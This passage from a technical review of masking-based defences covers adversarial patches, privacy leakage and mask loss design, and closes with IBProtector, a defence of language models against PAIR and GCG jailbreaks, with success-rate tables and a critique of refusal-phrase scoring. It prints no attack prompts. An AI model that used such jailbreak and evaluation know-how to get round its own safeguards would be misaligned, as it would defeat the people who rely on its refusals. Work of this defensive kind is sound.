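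With masks inside the network, the defence's accuracy was 83.2% on clean inputs, 56.6% under PGD and 73.0% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is suspiciously high, because AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack and the stated budget was 8/255 for both. Liu, Chen and colleagues say they ran AutoAttack at a less aggressive setting. They then tried an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which reduced the defence's accuracy from 50% to 26%, while the same network without the masks lost almost no accuracy. Against this attack, the masks seem to have made an adversarially trained network easier to fool.

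### Hiding the most influential regions

A patch must strongly influence a classifier to change its answer, so a defence can search for patches by measuring influence. *Concept-Based Masking* does this without knowing the patch's size or position. For each class, it collects images that the classifier assigns to that class and breaks the network's internal features into recurring patterns called concepts. It then estimates how much each concept affects the prediction. For a new image, it takes the two most influential concepts for the predicted class, maps where each one is active, and blurs the most active pixels on each map.

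The results for a ten-class subset of ImageNet show how the balance changes with the share blurred on each map:

| Share blurred per map | Clean accuracy | Patch covering 1% of the image | Patch covering 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.6% | 61.9% | 52.1% |
| 4% | 98.8% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 6% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| 8% | 96.8% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |

Going from 2% to 6% raises accuracy against the larger patch by 44 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7. Beyond 6%, the gains are small, probably because the mask already covers most patches and the extra blur falls mainly on the object. (With two maps, the total share blurred can be up to twice the figure in the first column.)

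Hiding an odd percentage of the image gives almost the same results as hiding the next even percentage. This would fit a defence that chooses what to hide from a map of 7 by 7 cells, the size of the last feature grid in a standard ResNet-50. Each cell would cover about 2% of the image. If so, the defence can only hide whole cells, however finely someone sets the percentage.

Using more concepts eventually makes the defence worse on every measure. With 10% blurred per map, going from one concept to two raised accuracy against the smaller patch from 92.0% to 95.6%. With five concepts it fell back to 93.2%, and clean accuracy dropped to 91.2%.

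### When the attacker steers the mask

A defence that hides influential regions can itself cause a misclassification, because the most influential region may be the best evidence for the correct label. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from different regions of a photograph of a dog. The head contributes 5 points for "dog", the body 2 and the tail 1. The attacker adds a patch that contributes points for "cat", and the defence hides the regions that contribute most, whichever label they support.

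| Points from the patch | Nothing hidden | One region hidden | Two regions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | cat, 9 to 8 | dog, 8 to 0 | dog, 3 to 0 |
| 4 | dog, 8 to 4 | cat, 4 to 3 | dog, 3 to 0 |
| 1.5 | dog, 8 to 1.5 | dog, 3 to 1.5 | cat, 1.5 to 1 |

The strong patch fools the undefended classifier, but the defence finds it. The patch worth 4 points is too weak to fool the undefended classifier, yet it succeeds once the defence has hidden the dog's head. Hiding a second region stops that patch but lets an even weaker one succeed.

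The published test of *Concept-Based Masking* could not detect this problem, because it measured robust accuracy only on images whose patch had already fooled the undefended classifier. If a weaker patch left the prediction at "dog", the defence would look for dog concepts and blur parts of the dog. Clean accuracy of 97.9% shows that the rest of the object is usually enough when there is no patch, but it does not show how weak a patch could be and still change the prediction once those parts are blurred.

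The paper includes no adaptive attack, but it acknowledges that attackers might build a patch that manipulates the concept scores and escapes the mask. It also warns that the concepts may not match the network's real reasoning, in which case the mask could miss the patch even if nobody has tried to manipulate it.

### Removing information without gaining robustness

A defence can also remove evidence that is hard to attack and leave the classifier with evidence that is easy to attack. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, July 2026), a study of privacy defences, suggests that this happens in practice. The researchers examined face classifiers under model inversion, an attack that uses a trained network to reconstruct the faces it learned from. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to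 the right person. They then tested the same classifiers on adversarial examples, using AutoAttack.

The three defences below aim to reduce the private information that a network holds. MID and BiDO penalise the dependence of its internal features on the input, while TL-DMI trains fewer of its parameters on the private images. The results are for a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs:

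| Defence | Leakage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.0005 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The classifiers that leak less are also easier to fool. Across 18 classifiers, a statistical model predicted leakage from clean and robust accuracy to within about four percentage points on average. Torp and colleagues argue that the defences push networks towards features that predict the label but look meaningless to people. A reconstruction attack can recover little recognisable detail from such features, but small changes to the image can easily reverse them. To test this, the researchers trained networks to use these features. Leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the networks became more vulnerable to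 adversarial examples.

The models differ in robustness only at tiny perturbation budgets. Both budgets in the table are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and at the usual budget of 8/255 every model scored 0%. The link also disappeared for another group of privacy defences, which disrupt the attacker's gradients.

The defences also did not clearly remove information. On a standard measure of how strongly a network's features depend on its input, most values for the three defended networks were about the same as for the undefended one. The study therefore shows that a defence designed to remove information can leave a classifier less robust, but not that removing information makes a classifier fragile.

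In a further experiment, Torp and colleagues hid pixels directly. They selected about 2% of the pixels in each training photograph and deleted the rest before training. The network still reached 91.0% test accuracy, and 59.2% of the reconstructions matched the right person. For comparison, the researchers trained a network on complete photographs and stopped early so that its accuracy was similar. With that network, 63.4% of the reconstructions matched. Deleting 97.8% of the pixels therefore removed little of what the attacker needed to reconstruct a face.

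## Loss terms that control a mask's size and make it binary

A defence can also learn where to hide input. It trains a small network that reads the input x and outputs the mask m, and the training loss determines what kind of mask comes out. Such a loss can combine four terms:

classification loss on m · x + (1 − m) · u  
+ s · Σ mᵢ  
+ b · Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)  
+ t · Σ |mᵢ − mⱼ|

The first term measures how badly the classifier does on the masked input, so it does little to make the network hide anything harmless. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a mask network to explain the decisions of image classifiers. With only the loss terms that preserve the classifier's behaviour, the mask kept nearly the whole image.

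The second term is a size penalty, which here adds s to the loss for each unit of input kept. The third is a binarisation penalty, which is zero when every mask value is 0 or 1. A value of 0.5 adds the most to it. The last term is a smoothness penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and so discourages scattered specks.

### Charging for what the mask keeps or what it hides

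The size penalty can also work the other way round, as a charge on hidden input, Σ (1 − mᵢ). The two versions suit different attacks. Suppose the charge is 0.1 per pixel, and the training images include attacked ones. The pixel values below are invented:

| Pixel | Drop in classification loss if kept | Charge for keeping | Charge for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 0.30 | keep | keep |
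| In the background | 0.02 | hide | keep |
| In an adversarial patch | −0.40 | hide | hide |

If each visible pixel adds a penalty of 0.1, a pixel stays visible only if it lowers the classification loss by more than 0.1. If the penalty applies to hidden pixels instead, a pixel stays visible unless it raises the classification loss by more than 0.1. The two penalties therefore give different results only for pixels that change the classification loss by 0.1 or less.

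Under a dense attack, background pixels contain part of the attacker's change and almost no evidence about the class, so a defence should hide them, and its loss should penalise the pixels it keeps. A patch attack leaves the background unaltered. Hiding the background then gains nothing and may remove useful context, so the loss should penalise the pixels the defence hides.

Whether the loss penalises hiding pixels or keeping them also affects what training data the defence needs. Few pixels in clean images do any harm, so a network penalised for hiding pixels learns to hide nothing unless its training images include patches. A network penalised for keeping pixels learns to produce a mask that keeps few of them, even if it trains only on clean images. But that mask may fail against a patch, because a patch can look like very strong evidence.

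### Masks designed to explain classifiers

Both charges appear in Fong and Vedaldi's explanation method, from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They optimise a separate mask for each image and leave the classifier unchanged. In their "deletion game", the aim is to destroy the classifier's score for a class by hiding as little as possible:

minimise λ · Σ (1 − mᵢ) + score on the masked image

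In the "preservation game", the aim is to keep the score high while showing as little as possible:

minimise λ · Σ mᵢ − score on the masked image

Their loss includes a smoothness term but no binarisation penalty, so the masks are soft. When they needed binary masks for a test, they blurred the soft ones and then applied a threshold.

Fong and Vedaldi tested the method on 5,000 adversarial images, although it was not designed as a defence. They made a deletion mask for the wrong label and applied it to the attacked image. The network returned to its original label 40.64% of the time and gave the true label 37.32% of the time. The masks also looked abnormal enough that a second network could tell attacked images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy.

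Using this as a defence would require that second network, because a deletion mask removes the evidence for whatever label the classifier predicts, which on a clean image is usually the correct one. The test also used a standard attack that did not take the masks into account.

*EXP-CAM*, a more recent example, combines a size penalty on kept pixels, a binarisation penalty and a smoothness penalty with several terms that keep the classifier's behaviour the same. It is not a defence either, and would fail in the opposite way because it preserves the label the classifier predicts. On an attacked image, it would search for the smallest region that supports the wrong label. It also trains a new mask network for every image, whereas a defence has to train one network on many images with their true labels, because the true label of a new image is unknown.

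### Smoothness

If 16 hidden pixels in an otherwise visible image form a 4 by 4 square, the square's border separates 16 pairs of neighbours, so the sum of differences is 16. If the hidden pixels are scattered, each one differs from all four of its neighbours and the sum is 64. The smoothness penalty is therefore four times as large for the scattered mask, although both masks hide the same area.

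This suits patches, which are single regions. It hinders a defence against sparse attacks, because hiding one altered pixel adds 4t to the loss on top of any size penalty. If the pixel raises the classification loss by less than this total, the network will leave it visible.

The smoothness term also discourages masks that change the classifier's answer by drawing a misleading pattern instead of removing evidence. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that adds structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that was meant to delete a pole but created sharp artefacts in the sky. Such masks are close to being adversarial examples themselves. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by penalising rough masks, shifting the mask by a few random pixels during optimisation, and enlarging it from a 28 by 28 grid so that it could not contain fine detail.

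Their smoothness term cubes the differences between neighbouring mask values, which can work against a binary mask. A sharp step from 0 to 1 adds 1³ = 1 to the term, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01. The term therefore strongly favours blurred edges, where mask values lie between 0 and 1. With the absolute differences used in *EXP-CAM*, both edges add 1.

### Why a soft mask hides little

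Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.90 and an attacker raises it to 0.93. With a mask value of 0.3 and a grey fill of 0.5, the classifier receives 0.620 for the original pixel and 0.629 for the attacked one. The mask has reduced the attacker's change from 0.03 to 0.009, but a later layer can recover exactly 0.90 and 0.93 by subtracting the fill's contribution of 0.35 and dividing by 0.3.

A classifier trained together with the mask can learn this correction, and some networks make it automatically. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, rescales each token's features to a fixed spread. If a mask multiplies all of a token's features by 0.3 just before this step, the normalisation cancels the mask almost completely.

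The size penalty is the same for a soft mask and a binary mask whose values have the same sum. If its weight is s, ten pixels with a mask value of 0.3 each add 3s to the loss, as do three visible pixels and seven hidden ones. The soft mask appears to hide 70% of the input but may hide nothing. The binarisation penalty, with weight b, distinguishes the two masks because it adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 × b = 2.1b for the soft mask and nothing for the binary one.

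Filling the hidden part with random noise also makes soft masks less useful. *EXP-CAM* includes a term that requires the classifier to give the same label when noise r replaces the hidden part. With a mask value of 0.3, the classifier receives 0.3x + 0.7r. If a later layer divides by 0.3, it gets x + 2.3r, so the noise grows along with the signal. No layer can subtract the noise, because it is different each time.

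### One pixel, step by step

How strong the binarisation penalty has to be depends on how much the pixel helps the classifier. For a single pixel with mask value m, suppose the total loss is

J(m) = −g·m + h·m²/2 + s·m + b·m(1 − m)

Here g and h are numbers that describe how useful the pixel is to the classifier, not the transformation g and classifier h from earlier formulas. As the pixel starts to become visible, the classification loss falls at a rate of g, and h measures how quickly that rate declines. Showing the pixel fully lowers the classification loss by g − h/2.

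The slope of the total loss is

J′(m) = s + b − g + (h − 2b)·m

and the slope itself changes at a rate of h − 2b. If b is less than h/2, this rate is positive and the curve is shaped like a bowl, so its lowest point may lie between 0 and 1. Once b exceeds h/2, the curve bends downwards. It then has no minimum in the interior, and the lowest value must be at m = 0 or m = 1. Since J(0) = 0 and J(1) = s − (g − h/2), keeping the pixel is better when

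g − h/2 > s

The weight b does not appear in this condition, because the binarisation penalty is zero at both ends.

Suppose g = 0.8 and h = 1, so the fully visible pixel is worth 0.3. With a size penalty of s = 0.2 and no binarisation penalty, the slope is zero at m = 0.6, so training produces a soft mask. Adding a binarisation penalty of b = 0.6 changes the slope to −0.2m. The loss then falls as m goes from 0 to 1, and training keeps the pixel. If s rises to 0.4 and b stays the same, the slope is 0.2 − 0.2m, so the loss rises as m goes from 0 to 1, and training hides the pixel. Both outcomes are right, because the pixel's value of 0.3 is above the first size penalty and below the second.

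A much larger weight can make training settle on the worse mask value. With b = 1.5 and s = 0.2, the slope is 0.9 − 2m, so the loss peaks at m = 0.45. Gradient descent moves downhill, so a mask value that starts below 0.45 ends at 0, where the total loss is 0, even though the loss at m = 1 is lower, at −0.1. As b grows further, the peak moves towards 0.5, and training merely rounds each initial mask value to 0 or 1.

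### Raising the weight gradually

The example suggests starting with a small b and increasing it during training. While b is below h/2, the curve has a single lowest point, so the starting value does not matter. This table shows where the pixel settles as b rises:

| Binarisation weight b | Mask value at s = 0.2 | Mask value at s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
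| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The pixel has already reached the correct end by the time the curve starts to bend downwards, and a larger weight then holds it there. This works for any g, h and s because, while b is below h/2, the lowest point lies above 0.5 exactly when g − h/2 exceeds s, which is also the condition for keeping the pixel.

So rounding the soft value of 0.6 at the end of training would have given the same answer. With several pixels, rounding can fail. Suppose two pixels carry the same evidence, so the classification loss depends only on the sum of their mask values, with the same g and h as before. At s = 0.2 the best sum is 0.6, which training might split into 0.31 and 0.29. Rounding hides both pixels and loses the evidence. If training continues with b = 0.6, the first value ends at 1 and the second at 0, which keeps the evidence and incurs the size penalty for only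 one pixel. But when pixels depend on each other in more complicated ways, even increasing b gradually does not guarantee the best mask.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, raise a loss weight during optimisation. For masks on images, the weight starts at 300 and doubles after one third and again after two thirds of the 1,600 steps. For masks on a network's internal features, it rises steadily from 0 to 1,500 over the first half of 300 steps.

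However, their weight multiplies a different penalty, which both controls the mask's size and makes it binary. They want the final weight to be as large as numerical precision allows, and do not cite the risk of getting stuck as a reason for the schedule. *EXP-CAM*, which does use m(1 − m), lists a single binarisation weight, between 0.3 and 3, for each example image. Its ablation, a test that changes or removes parts of a method, focuses on the size and smoothness terms. Raising weights gradually therefore has a precedent, but the argument for doing so with m(1 − m) is based on the derivation.

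### Fixing the area instead of its price

You cannot tell from a weight of 0.2 on a mask's area how much of an image the mask will hide. Fong and colleagues object that the classifier's score, the mask's area and its smoothness have no common unit, so masks made with different weights are hard to compare. In *EXP-CAM*, for instance, the weight on area ranges from 5.3 to 80 across five published examples.

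Fong and colleagues instead choose the share of the image to keep and look for the best mask of that size. They sort the mask values from smallest to largest and compare them with a perfect binary mask. Suppose the target is to keep half of four pixels and the current mask is (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1):

- Sorted mask: (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9)
- Target: (0, 0, 1, 1)
- Sum of squared differences: 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.15

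A mask of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the right total, but its penalty is 1. The comparison therefore pushes the values towards 0 and 1 without a separate binarisation term. The mask can also get stuck if the penalty's weight is large, because the smaller half of the values is pulled down and the larger half up, regardless of which pixels are in each. This is another reason to begin with a moderate weight.

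One way to get smooth masks without a smoothness penalty is to build each mask from overlapping soft-edged discs and take the largest value at each pixel. Ordinary blurring would average a small region of ones with its surroundings and lower its values. Taking the maximum keeps the centre at 1 while the edges fade.

They then repeated the search for several areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and took the smallest one that gave the classifier at least its original score. On 98.45% of the ImageNet images they checked, among the areas smaller than this one, a larger visible area never gave a lower score than a smaller one. However, these were clean images, and the search chose the visible regions to raise the class's score.

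A defence with a fixed mask area has a known masking rate, so it is easy to measure accuracy at several rates. But every image gets the same rate, even though a bird that fills the photograph and a bird in the distance need different amounts of visible area. A patch defence that always hides 5% of the image would also hide 5% of each image that contains no patch, whereas a penalty on hidden area could leave those images fully visible.

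### Gates that can reach exactly zero

The ideal size penalty would be the L0 norm, which counts the visible pixels. Ten pixels with mask values of 0.3 would then count as much as ten fully visible ones, so softening the mask would not reduce the penalty. But the L0 norm has no useful gradient, because it stays the same when a value moves from 0.3 to 0.2 and changes abruptly only at zero. *Explaining by Removing* describes the L1 penalty in Fong and Vedaldi's method, which sums the absolute mask values, as a continuous replacement for the L0 penalty.

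Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, get round this with random gates. They designed the method to remove unneeded weights from a network, but a gate can multiply a pixel just as well. Each gate has one learned number a, and each use draws a new random number q between 0 and 1:

1. Calculate c = sigmoid((log(q / (1 − q)) + a) / T), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the temperature T is a setting such as 0.5.
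2. Stretch the result slightly beyond both ends: c′ = 1.2c − 0.1.
3. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The result is the mask value m.

With a = 0 and T = 0.5, a draw of q = 0.1 gives c = 0.012 and c′ = −0.085, so the gate is exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5, and a draw of 0.8 gives exactly 1. Without the stretching, the gate could come very close to zero but never reach it, and later layers could scale the remainder back up.

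This recipe, called a hard-concrete gate, has a simple formula for the probability that the gate is not zero:

P(m > 0) = sigmoid(a − T · log(0.1 / 1.1))

For a = 0 and T = 0.5, a gate has a 77% probability of being open. The sum of these probabilities over all gates is the expected number of open gates. This sum changes smoothly with a, so it can serve as the size penalty in training.

A count penalty makes hidden values exactly zero but does not force visible ones to be 1. In the one-pixel example, suppose any mask value above zero adds a flat 0.2 to the loss and there is no binarisation penalty. The best visible value is then 0.8, compared with 0.6 when the penalty is proportional to the mask value. This hardly matters for a defence, because a pixel at 0.8 is about as visible as one at 1. A gate that stays near the middle is a bigger problem. With a = 0, 23% of draws are exactly 0 and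 23% are exactly 1, so more than half of the gates are soft. After training, Louizos and colleagues leave out the random number, which gives this gate a value of 0.5.

Researchers still use these gates to simplify networks. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies them to models of how materials respond to loads, because penalising the sum of the parameters' absolute values shrinks them but does not measure how many remain. The method samples the gates randomly only in the first training pass, then calculates them without noise.

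### Sampling a binary mask

A defence can also make the mask binary before the classifier sees it. The simplest way is to round each value to 0 or 1, but rounding blocks the gradient, as it did with bit-depth reduction. A straight-through estimator solves this by calculating the loss from the rounded value but calculating the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. *EXP-CAM* uses one alongside its binarisation penalty. The defender is using for training the same substitution that attackers use when gradients are missing.

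The borrowed gradient can be misleading. In the one-pixel example with s = 0.2 and b = 0, if the value before rounding is 0.7, the classifier receives the whole pixel. The slope at m = 1 is 0.4, so training lowers the value until it falls below 0.5 and the pixel disappears. The slope at m = 0 is −0.6, so training then raises the value again. The value keeps moving back and forth around 0.5, although the pixel is worth keeping.

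Bernoulli sampling replaces the rounding with a random draw. The network outputs a probability π for each position, and the mask value is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise. Every mask is therefore binary. In the example, the average total loss is

π · J(1) + (1 − π) · J(0) = −0.1π

This falls steadily as π rises, so an exact gradient would push π to 1, the correct answer, without any binarisation penalty.

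With the straight-through estimator, the answer changes. The estimator uses the slope at whichever mask value it draws, so the average slope is

π · 0.4 + (1 − π) · (−0.6) = π − 0.6

Training settles at π = 0.6, the same value the soft mask reached, and hides a useful pixel 40% of the time. Louizos and colleagues warn that straight-through gradients are biased. They also mention REINFORCE, an unbiased method that estimates the gradient from the losses of random draws, but its estimates vary widely from draw to draw.

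Another reason to sample applies to text, where a fractional mask value can produce an invalid token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* that a language model reads each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary, so multiplying token 21 by a mask value of 0.3 gives 6.3, which is not a token. Their defence, IBProtector, therefore uses Bernoulli sampling with a straight-through estimator. It protects language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. It also has a smoothness penalty, the average difference between the probabilities of neighbouring tokens, to avoid fragmented prompts.

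### Pulling probabilities towards a chosen rate

IBProtector controls how much of the prompt it keeps by comparing each probability π with a chosen rate r. For each token, the loss includes

D(π, r) = π · log(π / r) + (1 − π) · log((1 − π) / (1 − r))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares a draw that keeps the token with probability π with one that keeps it with probability r. Its slope is

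log(π / (1 − π)) − log(r / (1 − r))

The slope is zero only at π = r, negative below r and positive above it. The term therefore always pulls π towards r. At r = 0.5, its effect is the opposite of the binarisation penalty's:

| Probability or mask value | m(1 − m) | D with r = 0.5 | D with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
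| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The binarisation penalty is highest at 0.5, where the divergence with r = 0.5 is lowest. IBProtector's masks are binary because the defence samples them, and the divergence term makes the sampling more random.

Rewriting the formula shows how it relates to a size penalty:

D(π, r) = −H(π) + π · log((1 − r) / r) − log(1 − r)

H(π) is the entropy of the draw, a measure of its randomness that is highest at π = 0.5. The last part does not depend on π. The middle part is a penalty per unit of π, like s. If r is 0.1, the penalty is 2.2 for a token that is always kept. If r is above 0.5, the penalty is negative, which in effect penalises hiding. At r = 0.5, the penalty is zero and only the reward for randomness remains.

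Suppose keeping a token lowers the average classification loss by V, and the divergence has a weight of α. With an exact gradient, training settles at

π = sigmoid(V/α + log(r / (1 − r)))

For α = 0.1, this gives:

| Token | V | Kept when r = 0.5 | Kept when r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.3 | 95% | 69% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful | −0.3 | 5% | 0.6% |

With r = 0.5, an irrelevant token stays visible half the time. Lowering r hides irrelevant tokens more often but also removes more of the useful ones. A finite V cannot bring a probability to exactly 0 or 1, because the divergence becomes infinitely steep there.

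The divergence term comes from *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022), which uses it to explain predictions about graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. According to the paper, the divergence pushes every connection towards high randomness, and the classification loss counters this by reducing the randomness of the connections that matter. The explanation consists of the connections with the highest probabilities, so the other probabilities do not need to reach zero.

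Miao and colleagues use r = 0.7 by default, which penalises hiding. Setting r close to 0 often made the explanations worse or less stable. With r = 0.7, the method identified the relevant connections better than a tuned L1 penalty did. Removing the sampling and using the probabilities as a soft mask caused the largest drop in performance. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that randomness helps, and it is consistent with later layers being able to recover what a soft mask has scaled down. But r = 0.7 suits an explanation better than a defence, because it leaves irrelevant connections visible 70% of the time and an attacker could use them.

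Liu, Wang and colleagues say their version of the term limits the average number of tokens kept. At their default of r = 0.5, it does so only when the average is above one half. Below that, it pushes the average up. They also write that the term discourages "high-entropy masks whose value is 'almost' deterministic", meaning probabilities close to 0 or 1. The term does discourage such probabilities, but they have low entropy, not high. The phrase "high-entropy masks" could mislead a reader into expecting the term to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, as m(1 − m) does, when it pushes them away from both. In the paper's tests, lowering r reduced both successful jailbreaks and answers to harmless questions, as expected from a larger penalty for keeping tokens.

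## Learned masks in image and text defences

A mask network can learn where to hide input without any penalty on the mask's size. *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) trains one to protect an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object in a photograph. The attacker adds a patch that makes the detector miss objects such as pedestrians.

### A mask in front of a frozen detector

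The detector f keeps the weights it already has. A second network g, called MaskNet, reads the image and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The defence multiplies the image by this mask, which turns hidden pixels black, and passes the result to the detector. Training repeats two steps:

1. The attacker improves a patch p step by step to raise the detector's loss, using the weights of both networks.
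2. MaskNet adjusts its own weights to lower that loss.

Written as one objective, MaskNet's weights minimise the average of

max over p of L(f(x′ · g(x′)), y)

where x′ is the image with the patch, y lists the correct boxes and names, and L is the detector's loss.

This objective doesn't include the mask's size, but hiding too much raises the loss because the detector can't find objects that the mask covers. Chiang and colleagues argue that MaskNet must let clean pixels through to keep the loss low on clean images. On clean test images, its masks left almost everything visible. Most of each patched training image is also unaltered, so hiding too much of it raises the loss too. Even hiding empty background may raise the loss, since the detector learned from complete photographs. Some masks made the detector report objects that were not there.

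MaskNet is also trained without a binarisation penalty. If it gave a patch a mask value of 0.3, the detector would receive a dimmed patch, and the attacker could adjust the patch until the dimmed version fooled the detector. Training against this attacker therefore pushes the mask values on the patch towards zero.

The main test uses COCO photographs and the YOLOv3 object detector. The patch measures 80 by 80 pixels, which the paper gives as 20% of the input. If that means 20% of the width, the patch covers about 4% of the area. Scores are in mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

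| Defence | Clean | Patch of random noise | 10-step attack | 30-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 48.1 | 34.7 | 26.1 |
| Smoothing of regions with abrupt brightness changes | 48.9 | 45.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training | 51.6 | 49.4 | 45.4 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial Pixel Masking | 52.0 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 46.8 |

MaskNet and the adversarially trained detector were both trained only against 10-step patches. Against MaskNet, 30-step patches did little more damage than 10-step patches, but the adversarially trained detector lost another 3.5 points.

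### Why covering a patch costs so little

A patch replaces the pixels under it, so a mask that fits the patch exactly discards no evidence about the scene. Under a dense attack, hiding pixels usually removes evidence along with the perturbation.

The noise column shows how much of the damage comes from the patch covering part of the image. A noise patch lowers the undefended detector's score from 52.3 to 48.1, and no mask can recover what the patch covers. With the mask, the score is 46.8 under the 30-step attack, only 1.7 points below the 48.5 for a noise patch. The mask also reduces the average distance between the detector's features for attacked and clean images from 1.381 to 0.286.

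When there is no patch, the defence loses accuracy only if MaskNet hides something by mistake, and the loss here is 0.3 points. *Concept-Based Masking* instead blurs part of every image, even those without a patch.

Chiang and colleagues also let the detector's weights change during training. The score under the 30-step attack rose from 46.8 to 47.2, but the clean score fell from 52.0 to 51.1.

### When the patch gives the answer away

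The results are harder to interpret on INRIA, a small set of photographs of people. The attacker puts a patch on the middle of every person, which lowers the undefended detector's score from 87.4 to 0.5 after 30 steps. With the mask and a trainable detector, the clean score is 87.8 and the score under the same attack is 89.4. With a patch of random noise instead, the score is 92.2.

An attack should not make people easier to find, but Chiang and colleagues noticed a similar increase for the adversarially trained detector and suspect that it uses the patches to locate people. They say their own defence cannot do this because a masked patch contains only zeros, but a trainable detector could learn to use the black square in the middle of every person as a clue. When the detector stayed frozen, the scores were 83.0 on clean images, 84.7 with noise and 82.0 under attack, so most of the increase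 disappeared. The frozen version also loses 4.4 points of clean accuracy compared with the undefended detector, far more than on COCO. Chiang and colleagues say the trainable detector does better because the dataset is small, with 614 training images, and the attacked images serve as extra training data.

With the trainable detector, the score barely falls as the attack takes more steps, from 89.4 at 30 steps to 88.3 at 100, while the score with adversarial training falls from 77.8 to 48.6. The mask may be that robust, or the attack may have stalled. When the mask values are almost 0 on the patch and almost 1 elsewhere, small changes to the patch hardly affect what the detector receives, so the attacker's gradient nearly vanishes. An attack that starts from patches the mask only partly covers would be a better test.

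MaskNet also depends on its training patches, which for INRIA were all square, centred and 80% as wide as the person. With similar patches and a 50-step attack, the score was 88.6. It fell to 82.5 for patches half that size, 81.7 for patches lower on the body and 81.0 for patches twice as long as they were wide. Chiang and colleagues show failures in which some masks leave part of a patch visible and others cover people at the edge of the picture.

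### Keeping the informative part of a prompt

IBProtector, the jailbreak defence by Liu, Wang and colleagues, also trains a mask network in front of a frozen model. Unlike MaskNet's mask, its mask is meant to leave the harmful request visible and hide the wording that disguises or supports it, so that the language model can recognise the request and refuse.

The mask network, called the extractor, is a small language model with an added layer that gives each token a probability of being kept. The defence samples a mask from these probabilities and replaces the hidden tokens with full stops. The protected model then responds to the masked text.

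The extractor learns from 800 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a refusal, and 400 harmless questions, each paired with a normal answer. Its loss is

L_info + α · (L_M + λ · L_con)

L_info has two parts. The first is low when the protected model, given the masked prompt, assigns a high probability to the expected answer. The second penalises differences between the model's predictions for each word of that answer with and without the mask. On a harmless question, both parts favour keeping the words that matter. On a jailbreak prompt, they can conflict at the start of the answer, because the complete prompt makes the model likely to comply but the expected answer is a refusal.

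L_M is the divergence from the chosen rate r, and L_con is the smoothness penalty. The weight α sets how much both terms matter relative to preserving the answer. With α = 0, the extractor can still hide part of a jailbreak prompt, because hiding certain words makes the expected refusal more likely.

The main test used two published attacks, PAIR and GCG. These are the results for Vicuna-13B, an open language model from 2023:

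| Defence | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 82.5% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 62.5% | 32.5% | 94.8% |
| Unlearning harmful content | 66.7% | 40.8% | 92.2% |
| Self Defense, where the model checks its own answer | 44.2% | 12.5% | 79.6% |
| Smooth LLM, which changes random characters | 68.3% | 24.2% | 90.9% |
| RA-LLM, which removes random tokens | 34.2% | 8.3% | 95.2% |
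| Semantic Smooth, which summarises the prompt | 20.0% | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| IBProtector | 19.2% | 1.7% | 96.5% |

IBProtector has the best figures, but its lead over Semantic Smooth on PAIR is one prompt out of 120. The lead is much larger on LLaMA-2, another open model, where PAIR succeeds 16.7% of the time against IBProtector and 40.8% against Semantic Smooth. Smooth LLM and RA-LLM are designed to combine the answers to many random copies of a prompt, but in this test each used only one copy.

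The benign answering rate in the last column is the share of benign questions whose replies contain none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot". It differs from clean accuracy because a confident wrong answer still counts as answered, even when the mask caused the error by hiding an important word. Liu, Wang and colleagues use the same list to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded, so a confused apology counts as a successful defence.

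The token that replaces hidden words also affects the balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless questions. With random tokens instead of full stops, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 19.2% to 2.5%, but the model answered only 89.6% of the harmless questions. On LLaMA-2, random tokens lowered the answering rate from 97.0% to 67.4%. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that such input is unusual for the model.

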